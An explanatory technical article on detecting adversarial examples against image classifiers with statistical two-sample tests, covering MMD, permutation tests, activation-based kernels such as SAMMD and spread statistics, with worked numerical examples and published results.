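# Detecting the distribution shift caused by adversarial examples: statistical tests, reference sets and false alarms

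## What does a detector of adversarial distribution shift have to decide?

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong. One family of defences looks for them with a two-sample test, a procedure for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. The defender compares incoming inputs with a reference set of clean inputs, which nobody has altered to mislead the model, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. This doesn't require changing the model or guessing which attack is coming. Two-sample tests are much older than neural networks. *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon* (2025) traces them back at least to Karl Pearson's chi-squared test and to the t-test that William Sealy Gosset developed to compare crop yields.

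### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. In a neural network, x passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds learned constants and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting every negative value to zero. The results are the layer's activations. The last layer produces one score per class, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Activations in the later layers reflect what an image depicts more than its exact pixels, so many detectors compare activations instead of images.

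The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as samples that stay close to an original but change the model's prediction. It credits the term to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that deep image classifiers are easy to manipulate in this way. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal definition, in which the attacker starts from a clean input x and looks for an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move by at most 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. The L2 norm measures Euclidean distance over all the pixels together.

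Four attacks come up again and again:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss (its measure of error): x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps, pulling the result back inside the budget whenever it strays out.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants.
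- AutoAttack combines four attacks and is a common yardstick for robustness.

Detection results depend heavily on the choice of attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt a detector that caught 99 percent of FGSM images. Against their own stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81 percent and flagged 28 percent of clean images.

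The choice of data also matters, and MNIST can make a detector look better than it is. MNIST is a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs. The border pixels in MNIST are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks leave them slightly above zero, so a method that examines the right components of the image easily separates clean from adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner found that the same method detected no difference on CIFAR-10.

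### The null hypothesis and the two error rates

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, a recent detection method, set the problem up in the standard way. The reference set X = {x₁, …, xₙ} comes from a distribution P, the distribution of clean inputs. The incoming queries Y = {y₁, …, yₘ} come from some distribution Q. The null hypothesis, which the detector maintains until the data contradict it, is

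H₀: P = Q, against the alternative H₁: P ≠ Q.

The detector computes a test statistic T(X, Y), a number that should grow as the two samples diverge, and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold t. The false-alarm rate, or type I error rate, is the probability that T > t when the queries are clean. The detection rate, usually called power for a test on a batch, is the probability that T > t when the queries include adversarial examples.

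The defender can choose only the false-alarm rate. They pick a tolerable rate α, commonly 5 percent, and set the threshold t at the value that T exceeds with probability α on clean data. The detection rate then depends on the attack, the amount of data and how well the statistic suits the kind of difference present. *Compress Then Test* (2023) describes the usual aim of test design as holding the false-alarm rate at α while missing as few real differences as possible, at least among those that are not too slight.

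A detection rate is close to meaningless on its own, because lowering the threshold will always raise it, and a detector that flags everything catches every attack. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) injected artificial changes into a 137.5-million-row table from the e-commerce company Trendyol and ran five two-sample tests on it. Three of the tests flagged every altered stretch of data, but they also flagged between 98 and 100 percent of the unaltered stretches.

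Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. Carlini and Wagner point out that 60 percent accuracy can be very useful or entirely useless. On a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, a detector scores 60 percent if it catches a fifth of the attacks and never flags a clean image, but also if it catches every attack and flags four-fifths of the clean images.

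Attacks are also rare in most traffic, so most alarms can be false even when a detector catches most attacks. When Carlini and Wagner tried two early detectors on CIFAR-10, catching 70 percent of the adversarial images meant flagging 40 percent of the clean ones. At those rates, a detector checking 1,000 images, 10 of them adversarial, would raise about 403 alarms, of which 7 would be correct. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, the detection rate at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

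Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose one clean input in ten scores higher than every adversarial input, and the other nine score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.9, but the detector catches no adversarial inputs at any false-alarm rate below 10 percent.

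### Testing a batch and testing one input

A detector may have to decide whether something is wrong with the traffic or whether a particular image is adversarial, and evidence for one decision is often of little use for the other.

A batch test compares a group of queries with the reference set and returns one verdict for the whole group. By combining evidence across queries, it can detect shifts too small to detect reliably in a single query. Suppose an attack raises a normally distributed score by a fifth of its standard deviation. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a test on one image detects the attack about 7 percent of the time, barely more often than it flags a clean image. A test on the average score of 100 attacked images detects it about 64 percent of the time, and with 400 images, about 99 percent.

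The drawback of testing inputs as a batch is that the result does not identify which ones are adversarial. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, an early paper on the batch approach, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) compare it to an intrusion alarm that reveals an intruder's presence but not the specific intrusion. They acknowledge that this may be unacceptable where security is critical. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) likewise say in *Failing Loudly*, a benchmark of methods for detecting changes in data, that their tests capture the overall shift and cannot decide whether any given sample belongs to the original distribution.

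With a single query, the null hypothesis becomes "this input came from P", and the problem becomes anomaly detection. The detector gives the input a score and flags it if clean inputs rarely score that high. But clean data include many unusual photographs, which can easily look less typical than carefully made adversarial ones. Detection also faces a theoretical barrier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a robust detector for attacks of size ε would yield a similarly robust, though computationally impractical, classifier for attacks of size ε/2.

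Zhou and colleagues see batch tests and single-input detectors as complementary. In their account, a batch test monitors a queue of recent queries, and if it raises an alarm, the operator slows down the source, switches on a defence that uses more resources or sends the traffic to a person. A single-input detector can then look for the adversarial inputs in the flagged batch. This seems sensible for a busy online service, but less so for a system that has to act on each image as it arrives.

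The false-alarm rates of the two tasks are not comparable either. A service that receives a million clean images a day and tests them in batches of 50 will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day if the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. If it tests every image separately at the same rate, it will raise about 50,000.

### Three causes of the same alarm

Sticking a pattern on a stop sign that is designed to make a road-sign classifier misread it is an attack. Pointing the classifier's camera at a restaurant menu produces an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a source unlike the training data, whether or not anyone meant harm. Snow on half the signs in winter is a benign shift, a change in the incoming data that no attacker caused. The last two can overlap, since a benign shift may bring in OOD inputs.

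All three make Q differ from P and so can set off a test of P = Q, but each calls for a different response: blocking the source, declining to classify the input, or collecting a new reference set. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the data differ, but not why. Zhou and colleagues state that their test concerns equality of distributions "rather than adversariality", and that it relies on a reference set representative of the data the system meets in use. If the reference images were all taken in summer, the guarantee about false alarms does not cover images with snow.

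An alarm also does not show that accuracy has fallen. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, examines four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, on which accuracy fell by less than about 4.8 percentage points on new data. Every standard shift detector in the comparison still separated old data from new with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Accuracy depends only on how much of the data falls where the model makes mistakes, so when data shifts only among the cases the model gets right, a detector will register the change but accuracy will stay the same.

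"Benign" has two meanings, which causes some confusion. Rabanser and colleagues use it for shifts that barely affect performance, whether or not an attacker caused them. In work on attacks, it usually means that no attacker was involved. A new hospital scanner that ruins a classifier's accuracy is benign only in the second sense.

### Must adversarial examples differ from clean data?

Grosse and colleagues argue that Q must differ from P under attack, even though an attacker tries to change as little as possible. A classifier learns only an approximation of the real distribution of the images in a class, because its training set is finite. If the adversarial images of a class followed this learned distribution, the classifier would label them correctly, but by definition it does not. They must therefore follow some other distribution, and a consistent test (one whose probability of finding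 any real difference approaches 1 as the samples grow) can in principle detect them.

Strictly, this proves less than a detector needs, because the reference set is a sample of real clean images, not of the distribution the classifier has learned. Grosse and colleagues also hold that adversarial examples are consistent with the real distribution, because each one still belongs to its original class, just as an altered picture of a 7 still shows a 7.

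The argument does hold if we assume that the true label of an image depends only on the image. Whether the classifier gets an image wrong then also depends only on the image, so the error rate would be the same under P and Q if they were the same distribution. If the classifier has a 5 percent error rate on clean images and a 100 percent error rate on attacked ones, P and Q must therefore differ greatly. But to use this difference, a defender would have to know which images the classifier gets wrong, and a defender who knew that would not need a detector.

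The defender has to find some other trace of the attack, which may be small even if the argument is correct. Grosse and colleagues concede that a consistent test may need a "possibly infinite" number of examples. They hypothesize that a modest number is enough, and their experiments supported this for most of the attacks they tried.

Carlini and Wagner then ran the same kind of test against their stronger attack, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions based on the average similarity of points within and across the samples. The test found no significant difference with 100 images, and on CIFAR-10 it found none even with all 10,000 images in the test set. This is less surprising given how small the changes are. Elsewhere in the paper, they report an average L2 distance of 0.169 between a clean CIFAR-10 image and its adversarial version for an undefended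 network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that distance spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than 1/255, while the images themselves differ from one another by far more.

Pullu and colleagues found something similar when they reproduced the *Failing Loudly* benchmark in 2026, this time with FGSM. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per test, MMD on raw pixels raised an alarm in only one of 15 trials (7 percent), and tests that compared the images one pixel at a time never did. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about as many alarms on clean images. Some of the batches were only one-tenth adversarial, which makes detection harder, but others were entirely adversarial.

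*Compress Then Test* gives a theoretical guarantee that tests of this type can tell any two distributions apart "given sufficiently large samples", provided the similarity measure is of a suitable kind. The sample size needed depends on the difference between the distributions and on the statistic. *Kernel Embeddings and the Separation of Measure Phenomenon* notes that two distributions in high dimensions can differ in so many ways that it is hard to choose a good statistic without knowing which difference to look for.

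Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification". Zhou and colleagues later made such modifications. They compare activations instead of pixels and use statistics designed around the behaviour of adversarial examples. With perturbations limited to 4/255, they detect batches of just ten PGD images on CIFAR-10 essentially every time. The two results are not directly comparable, because PGD tends to change images as much as the limit allows, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. Still, the choice of statistic can greatly affect how easy the same kind of data is to detect.

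## How does a two-sample test compare a batch with a reference set?

Most batch detectors for adversarial examples use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as their test statistic and set the threshold with a permutation test. This test pools the two samples and randomly splits them again many times to estimate how large the statistic gets by chance.

### Kernels and mean embeddings

The simplest way to compare two samples is by their averages, but this can miss differences in spread or shape. MMD compares the averages of many features of the data at once, so it can detect these differences too.

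A kernel makes this practical. It is a function k(u, v) that gives the similarity of two inputs, and the most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²),

which equals 1 when u and v are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number γ controls how quickly it falls. Every kernel corresponds to a feature map φ that turns an input into a list of numbers, and k(u, v) is the inner product of the two lists: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. For the Gaussian kernel the lists are infinitely long, but nobody has to write them out, since k gives the inner product directly.

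The mean embedding of P, written μ_P, is the average of φ(x) over inputs x from P. MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings:

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

The kernel determines how much of a distribution its mean embedding captures. If the inputs are single numbers and k(u, v) = uv, then φ(u) is u, the mean embedding is the ordinary mean, and MMD is the difference between two means. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues note in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different kurtosis (roughly, heaviness of the tails). With the Gaussian kernel, by contrast, MMD is zero only when P = Q.

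The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest amount by which a function's average under P can exceed its average under Q, among functions that are smooth in a sense set by the kernel. At any point t, the function that reaches this maximum is proportional to the average similarity of t to inputs from P minus the average similarity of t to inputs from Q, so it is positive where P is denser and negative where Q is denser.

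### Estimating MMD from samples

A defender has samples rather than distributions. With n reference inputs and m queries, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference inputs, and the second is the average similarity between two different queries. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference input and a query. If both samples come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the total should be close to zero. If the queries come from a different distribution, inputs resemble their own group more than the other group, and the total is positive.

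The sums leave out each input's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel and would push the estimate up. Without these self-comparisons, the estimate is correct on average, though it can be negative for a particular sample. Some detectors use a biased version that keeps them. When the two samples are the same size, this doesn't change the result of a permutation test, because the self-comparisons add the same amount to every shuffle.

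The choice of γ matters more. A very large γ makes every input resemble only itself, and a very small one makes all inputs look alike. A common rule of thumb is the median heuristic. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses it to compare a network's internal representations of 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed inputs, setting γ = 1/(median distance)², with the median taken over the pooled data.

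Suppose the reference values are 0, 1 and 2 and the queries are 5, 6 and 7. The 15 pairwise distances have a median of 4, so γ = 1/16. Two values have a similarity of 0.94 at distance 1, 0.57 at distance 3 and 0.05 at distance 7. The average similarity is 0.886 within the reference values, 0.886 within the queries and 0.244 between the two groups. The estimate is 0.886 + 0.886 − 2 × 0.244, or about 1.28.

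Other statistics, such as the energy distance, can also compare the two groups. The energy distance uses distances instead of the similarities used by MMD. It is twice the average distance between the groups, minus the average distance within each group. Replacing the kernel in MMD with the negative of the distance gives the same formula, which has no γ to choose. In the example, the energy distance is 2 × 5 − 1.33 − 1.33, or about 7.3.

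In a classifier two-sample test, the defender trains a new classifier on part of the data to tell reference inputs from queries, then counts how often it is right on the rest. If P = Q, the classifier can only guess, and it would get 59 or more out of 100 right about 4 percent of the time. The classifier learns useful features by itself, but the data used to train it can't also be used for testing, and a defender with 50 queries has little to spare.

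### The permutation test

Whether 1.28 is large depends on the kernel, the sample sizes and the distribution of clean inputs, which the defender does not know. The permutation test gets around this by using the data to set the threshold. As Zhou and colleagues lay it out, the procedure is:

1. Compute the statistic T on the actual reference set and query batch.
2. Pool all n + m inputs and shuffle them.
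3. Call the first n inputs "reference" and the remaining m "queries", and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are R shuffled values.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as T. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1).
6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most α.

The shuffles take less computation than they appear to, because the similarities between pairs of inputs do not change with the labels. The computer calculates the similarities once and recomputes only the sums for each shuffle.

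The test controls false alarms because, when the queries are clean, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary. Formally, the test assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping reference inputs with queries would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution always satisfy this assumption. Under this assumption, the observed value of T is equally likely to have any rank among the R + 1 values. With 99 shuffles, the chance that it ranks in the top five out of 100 is 5 percent. Ties can only lower this chance, because the test counts them against an alarm.

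This argument holds for any sample size, any shape of P and any statistic, good or bad. A useless statistic would have the same false-alarm rate as a good one but would fail to detect attacks. The test finds a new threshold for each pool of inputs, and Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, add that this threshold should not be read as an estimate of a fixed cut-off for clean data. The guarantee holds even when the threshold varies a great deal from pool to pool.

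The argument requires the statistic to treat the observed split like any other. The median heuristic meets this requirement because it uses only the pooled data, which shuffling leaves unchanged. But if a defender tunes γ to make the observed split stand out and then keeps that γ for the shuffles, false alarms increase. Zhou and colleagues estimate their statistic's weights from clean data before the test, and their proof requires that data to be independent of the inputs under test. Exchangeability can also fail when clean queries depend on one another, as successive frames of a video do.

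Some thresholds don't require shuffling. Gretton and colleagues derive one from a worst-case bound that holds at any sample size, but it is very conservative. With a Gaussian kernel, equal sample sizes and α at 5 percent, the test cannot raise an alarm with fewer than 12 inputs in each sample, however different the samples are. Other thresholds come from the distribution that the statistic approaches as samples grow, so they may be inaccurate for small batches. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) describes both the permutation and large-sample approaches and uses permutation, which controls false alarms at any sample size.

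### Twenty splits by hand

Six values can form two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, so the test can use every split instead of random shuffles. The observed split, 0, 1, 2 against 5, 6, 7, has an estimate of 1.28. Swapping the groups, so that 5, 6, 7 are the reference values, gives the same estimate because MMD is symmetric. The next largest estimate is only 0.02, for 0, 1, 5 against 2, 6, 7 and the same split with the groups swapped. The other 16 splits have negative estimates, and the average over all 20 is exactly zero.

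Two of the 20 splits are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. A test at the 5 percent level therefore cannot raise an alarm, even though the two groups do not overlap. Moving the queries to 500, 600 and 700 would not help, because the p-value depends only on the rank of the observed split, which is already the highest possible.

More data helps. With four values in each group there are 70 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. Four reference values and three queries give the same minimum. They allow only 35 splits, but groups of unequal size can't be swapped to make a mirror-image split, so the smallest p-value is 1/35. This helps a defender, who can usually collect clean reference inputs more easily than wait for queries. With 100 reference inputs, even two queries allow 5,151 splits.

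The permutation test guarantees the false-alarm rate, but it does not guarantee that a shifted batch will probably produce a small enough p-value. Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee detection of every difference at a fixed sample size. In a version of their construction, someone collects 10,000 clean images and then sends batches of 100, picking each image at random from the collection, with replacement. The distribution of these queries is not P, since it contains only 10,000 images. But about 61 percent of the batches contain no repeats, and such a batch is statistically identical to 100 fresh clean images for anyone who doesn't know the collection. Any guarantee about detection therefore has to assume something about how the attack changes the data.

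### How many shuffles, and which ones

One hundred pooled examples can be split into two groups of 50 in about 10²⁹ ways, so in practice the test uses a limited number of random shuffles. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any number of shuffles, but a 5 percent test needs at least 19, because with fewer the p-value cannot reach 0.05. With exactly 19, the detector raises an alarm only if the observed value exceeds the values from all the shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that the only drawback of using few shuffles is a lower detection rate, provided the p-value is calculated correctly.

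The usual mistake is to forget the "+ 1" and use b/R, the fraction of shuffled values that are at least as large as T, which leaves out the observed split. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) explains that leaving every input where it is counts as one of the possible permutations, so a full list of permutations would always include it and the p-value could never be zero.

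Phipson and Smyth calculate how much leaving out the observed split raises the false-alarm rate. With 20 random shuffles, a test at a nominal 5 percent has a real false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5 percent. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1 percent, and the difference hardly matters. But a test at a nominal 0.1 percent would still produce twice as many false alarms as it should, and about once in 1,001 tests clean data would get a p-value of exactly zero, which is a false alarm at any threshold. In genetics, the field they were concerned with, a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene differed between the groups. The formula in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* also leaves out the observed split, but with the 1,000 shuffles it uses, this is harmless at the 5 percent level.

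The false-alarm rate also depends on which shuffles the test draws from. Hemerik and Goeman warn that balanced shuffles, in which each new group takes exactly half its members from each old group, can produce too many false alarms. Ramdas and colleagues give a small example of how restricting the shuffles can go wrong. Two of four clean measurements are reference values, the other two are queries, and the statistic is the sum of the reference values. The test compares the observed arrangement only with the two permutations that swap the groups completely. Both swaps give the sum of the queries, so half the time the observed sum exceeds both and the p-value is 1/3. A test that should have a false-alarm rate of at most one third therefore has a rate of one half. Drawing uniformly from all permutations avoids the problem.

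### The first results, in 2017

Grosse and colleagues tested batches of adversarial examples in this way in 2017, using the raw input features. They had three datasets:

- MNIST, the handwritten digits.
- DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. They reduced its binary features to 955.
- MicroRNA, with five measurements from each of 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from people with breast cancer.

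The classifiers included neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a flat boundary. Besides FGSM, the attacks included the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few well-chosen features, and two attacks designed for SVMs and decision trees.

Each test used MMD with a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 rounds of resampling and a 5 percent threshold. Grosse and colleagues repeated each test 200 times on random samples and called an attack "confidently detected" only if all 200 tests rejected the null hypothesis. This standard is demanding, since 200 rejections in 200 tests suggest a detection rate above roughly 98.5 percent. On clean data, the test accepted the null hypothesis about 95 percent of the time, as expected. The table gives the number of adversarial inputs needed for confident detection.

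| Dataset | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | Not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | Not run | 50 |

The decision-tree attack changed an average of one pixel per digit. In a separate measurement on sets of 1,000 digits, the MMD between clean training data and attacked data was 0.100, slightly less than the 0.105 between clean training data and clean test data. JSMA, which changed about 20 pixels, raised the MMD to 0.14, and a strong FGSM attack raised it to 0.60. The attacks ranked in the same order by energy distance. Mirroring the digits gave an MMD of 0.31, more than the 0.28 for a weaker FGSM attack, so the size of the statistic did not show whether an attack had caused the shift.

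Testing each class separately helped in some cases. It reduced the number of inputs needed to detect the decision-tree attack on MNIST to 50, but only when Grosse and colleagues sorted the altered digits by their original class, which a defender would not know. When they sorted the digits by the class the model predicted, 500 inputs were still not enough.

Some of the successful detections were also easier than they look. The FGSM attack on MNIST could change each pixel by up to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 70/255, far more than the 8/255 common in later work on colour images. DREBIN's features are all 0 or 1, while FGSM and the SVM attack produce values in between. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes those attacks straightforward to detect, and a defender could detect them without statistics, by checking for values other than 0 and 1.

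### A stronger attack

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner applied the same test to adversarial examples from their own attack, after confirming that it did not flag clean images. The test failed to detect the attack with 100 images (apparently MNIST digits) and with 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, although they had not designed the adversarial examples to evade it.

This was a serious failure because the conditions favoured the defender. Every query in the batch was adversarial, the attacker ignored the test, and 10,000 queries are far more than most defenders could wait for. So the earlier results for large, crude perturbations did not carry over to small, optimised ones.

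A p-value above 0.05 means that one statistic, with one kernel, did not find a difference in the data it had. It does not show that adversarial and clean images have the same distribution. Carlini and Wagner were pessimistic about other statistical tests because they considered MMD one of the most powerful, but MMD's power on a real batch depends heavily on the kernel and the features it compares.

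For their 10,000-image result, Carlini and Wagner used the whole test set but do not report how they divided it between the two samples. If the reference set contained the clean originals of the adversarial images, the two samples would match each other more closely than randomly shuffled samples, because shuffling puts many originals in the same sample as their near-identical altered copies. The test would then be biased against finding a difference. Grosse and colleagues drew their samples at random from 60,000 images and noted that an original and its altered copy would rarely end up in the same batch.

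They also describe the test as rejecting the null hypothesis when the observed MMD is smaller than the shuffled one, which is backwards and could confuse anyone trying to reproduce it. The fraction they report as the p-value is correct, though, so this slip may not have affected the results.

Gao, Liu and colleagues later repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including FGSM and PGD, in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2021). The Gaussian-kernel test failed again, so the strength of Carlini and Wagner's attack cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the failure to comparing raw pixels with an untuned Gaussian kernel.

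## Why do tests on internal activations find shifts that pixel tests miss?

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure of the pixel tests largely to the untuned Gaussian kernel. They also name dependence between queries, but that mainly affects false alarms. The kernel responds very little to an attack, as a rough calculation shows. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, the squared distance between two unrelated images averages about 384. An attack that moves every value in one of them by 8/255, in a pattern unrelated to either image, raises this to about 387. With the kernel's γ set to 1/384, the similarity of the pair falls from 0.368 to 0.365. A pixel test has to detect changes this small among clean images that vary far more.

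When Gao and colleagues tuned the bandwidth, which γ controls, to maximise detection, the Gaussian test on pixels did much better against FGSM and against Square, an attack that needs only the classifier's output scores. They also trained a neural network on pixels to serve as the kernel, and the test with that kernel did much better against both attacks too. Pixels therefore contain evidence of these attacks, but a test needs a good kernel to detect it.

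### What the later layers add

In a standard image classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations in the second-to-last layer, plus a constant. An attack can therefore change the label only by moving these activations across a boundary between two classes. Unless the image was already close to a boundary, the activations must change substantially, even if the pixels barely change.

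Gao and colleagues plotted these activations for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two standard image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. The clean images formed a cluster for each class, but the adversarial images did not.

An attack can change the classifier's labels without changing the overall distribution of activations. Suppose an attack made the classifier label every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, and gave each altered image the activations typical of clean images in its new class. The overall distribution of activations would stay the same, although the classifier got every image wrong. The argument that adversarial images must differ from clean ones applies to the images but not to their activations, because a network can map very different images to the same activations. Activation tests work because ordinary attacks are designed only to change the label, and so tend to produce unusual activations.

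### A kernel that combines activations and pixels

Gao and colleagues built their test, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), around the kernel

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) s(x, y) + ε₀] q(x, y).

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the second-to-last layer's activations, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the perturbation budget. Two images get a high similarity only if both their activations and their pixels are close. The ε₀ term keeps some weight on pixels alone, so MMD is still zero only when the two distributions of images are identical. In theory, a test can therefore detect the difference in the cats-and-dogs case, though it might need a huge sample.

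The kernel has three parameters: ε₀ and the two bandwidths. To choose them, SAMMD maximises an approximation of the detection rate. For large samples of n independent images each, the detection rate is roughly

Φ(√n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, σ measures how much the MMD estimate varies from sample to sample, and r sets the threshold. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the method looks for the parameters that maximise

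J = MMD²/σ.

A kernel that doubles MMD² but triples σ makes detection harder, so maximising MMD alone would be a mistake. Doubling J increases the first term as much as collecting four times as many images.

Estimating J requires examples of both clean and suspicious inputs. Tuning the kernel on the queries under test would increase false alarms, so SAMMD splits the reference set and the queries into two parts, trains the kernel on one and runs the test on the other. In the experiments, training used 500 clean and 500 adversarial images. A defender using the same procedure would need hundreds of queries from a suspicious source before running the first test.

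With 500 images per test and perturbations limited to 8/255, SAMMD had the highest detection rate of the tests compared against FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two other attacks. It also did best on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and on a reduced version of ImageNet. Its false-alarm rates on clean data from these two datasets were 5.3 and 4.9 percent, close to the intended 5 percent.

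Tests on activations outperformed both the tuned Gaussian kernel on pixels and the neural-network kernel trained on pixels. This is probably because the classifier had already learned useful features from 50,000 labelled images, while the neural-network kernel had to learn them from the 1,000 images set aside for tuning. SAMMD, which uses the classifier's features, was also faster than the neural-network kernel. Training and testing took about 12.5 seconds for SAMMD, 47 seconds for the neural-network kernel and 1.2 seconds for an untuned Gaussian.

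The bandwidth seems to matter much less once the test uses activations. When Zhou and colleagues later varied it by a factor of 16, SAMMD's detection rate against a weak PGD attack stayed between 28 and 32 percent. This suggests that most of SAMMD's advantage comes from the features rather than the tuning.

### Differences in spread

SAMMD still needs large batches. Zhou and colleagues argue that tuning cannot fix this, because MMD is a poor summary of how adversarial activations differ from clean ones. They plotted MMD against the variance of the activations for many clean and adversarial batches. The adversarial batches had clearly higher variance, but their MMD values largely overlapped with those of the clean ones.

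The formula for MMD shows why. Let A be the average similarity within the reference set, B the average similarity within the queries, and C the average similarity between the two groups, so that

MMD²ᵤ = A + B − 2C.

If an attack spreads the activations out without moving their centre, B and C both fall, and the changes largely cancel. MMD would detect the difference with a suitable kernel and enough queries, but random variation easily hides it when there are only ten.

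Zhou and colleagues' first statistic, variance discrepancy (VD), measures spread directly. The spread of a sample Z, written V̂(Z), is the average similarity of an input to itself minus the average similarity between different inputs. For a Gaussian kernel the self-similarity is always 1, so V̂(X) = 1 − A and V̂(Y) = 1 − B. The statistic is

VD = (V̂(X) − V̂(Y))² = (A − B)².

MMD adds A and B, while VD squares the difference between them and leaves out C. Because of the squaring, VD grows whether the attack makes the activations more or less spread out.

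The six-number example from the permutation test shows what each statistic can detect. With reference values 0, 1 and 2 and queries 5, 6 and 7, MMD²ᵤ was 1.28, but VD is zero because the queries have the same spacing as the reference values. If the queries are instead −3, 1 and 5, they have the same mean as the reference values but are four times as far apart. With γ still at 1/16, A is 0.886, B is 0.251 and C is 0.575. MMD²ᵤ is then about −0.01, which gives no sign of a difference, while VD is 0.40.

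VD reduces the spread of hundreds of activations to a single number, which helps with small batches. Zhou and colleagues compared it with an older statistic, maximum variance discrepancy, which also compares the directions in which the data vary. With 50 queries, VD detected FGSM batches 96 percent of the time and the older statistic 52 percent. For PGD, the rates were 60 and 46 percent. A full description of the spread contains more information but is harder to estimate from 50 inputs.

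### Sensitivity to random noise

The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), measures how the activations move when someone adds a little random noise to the input. The idea is that adversarial examples often lie close to a boundary between classes and depend on fragile features, so the same noise should affect them differently from clean images. The procedure is:

1. Make K noisy copies of each input x by adding normally distributed noise δ₁, …, δ_K. Zhou and colleagues used 200 copies and a standard deviation of 1/255 per pixel value.
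2. Run the copies through the classifier, record the activations f(x + δₖ), and compute their average f̄ₓ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Σₓ = [1/(K − 1)] Σₖ (f(x + δₖ) − f̄ₓ)(f(x + δₖ) − f̄ₓ)ᵀ, which describes how far the activations move and in which directions.
4. Compute the squared MMD between the matrices from the reference set and the matrices from the queries.

Step 4 uses the same formula as before, with covariance matrices in place of images. The kernel is a Gaussian function of the distance between two matrices, or between their logarithms. The method first reduces the number of dimensions to keep the matrices small.

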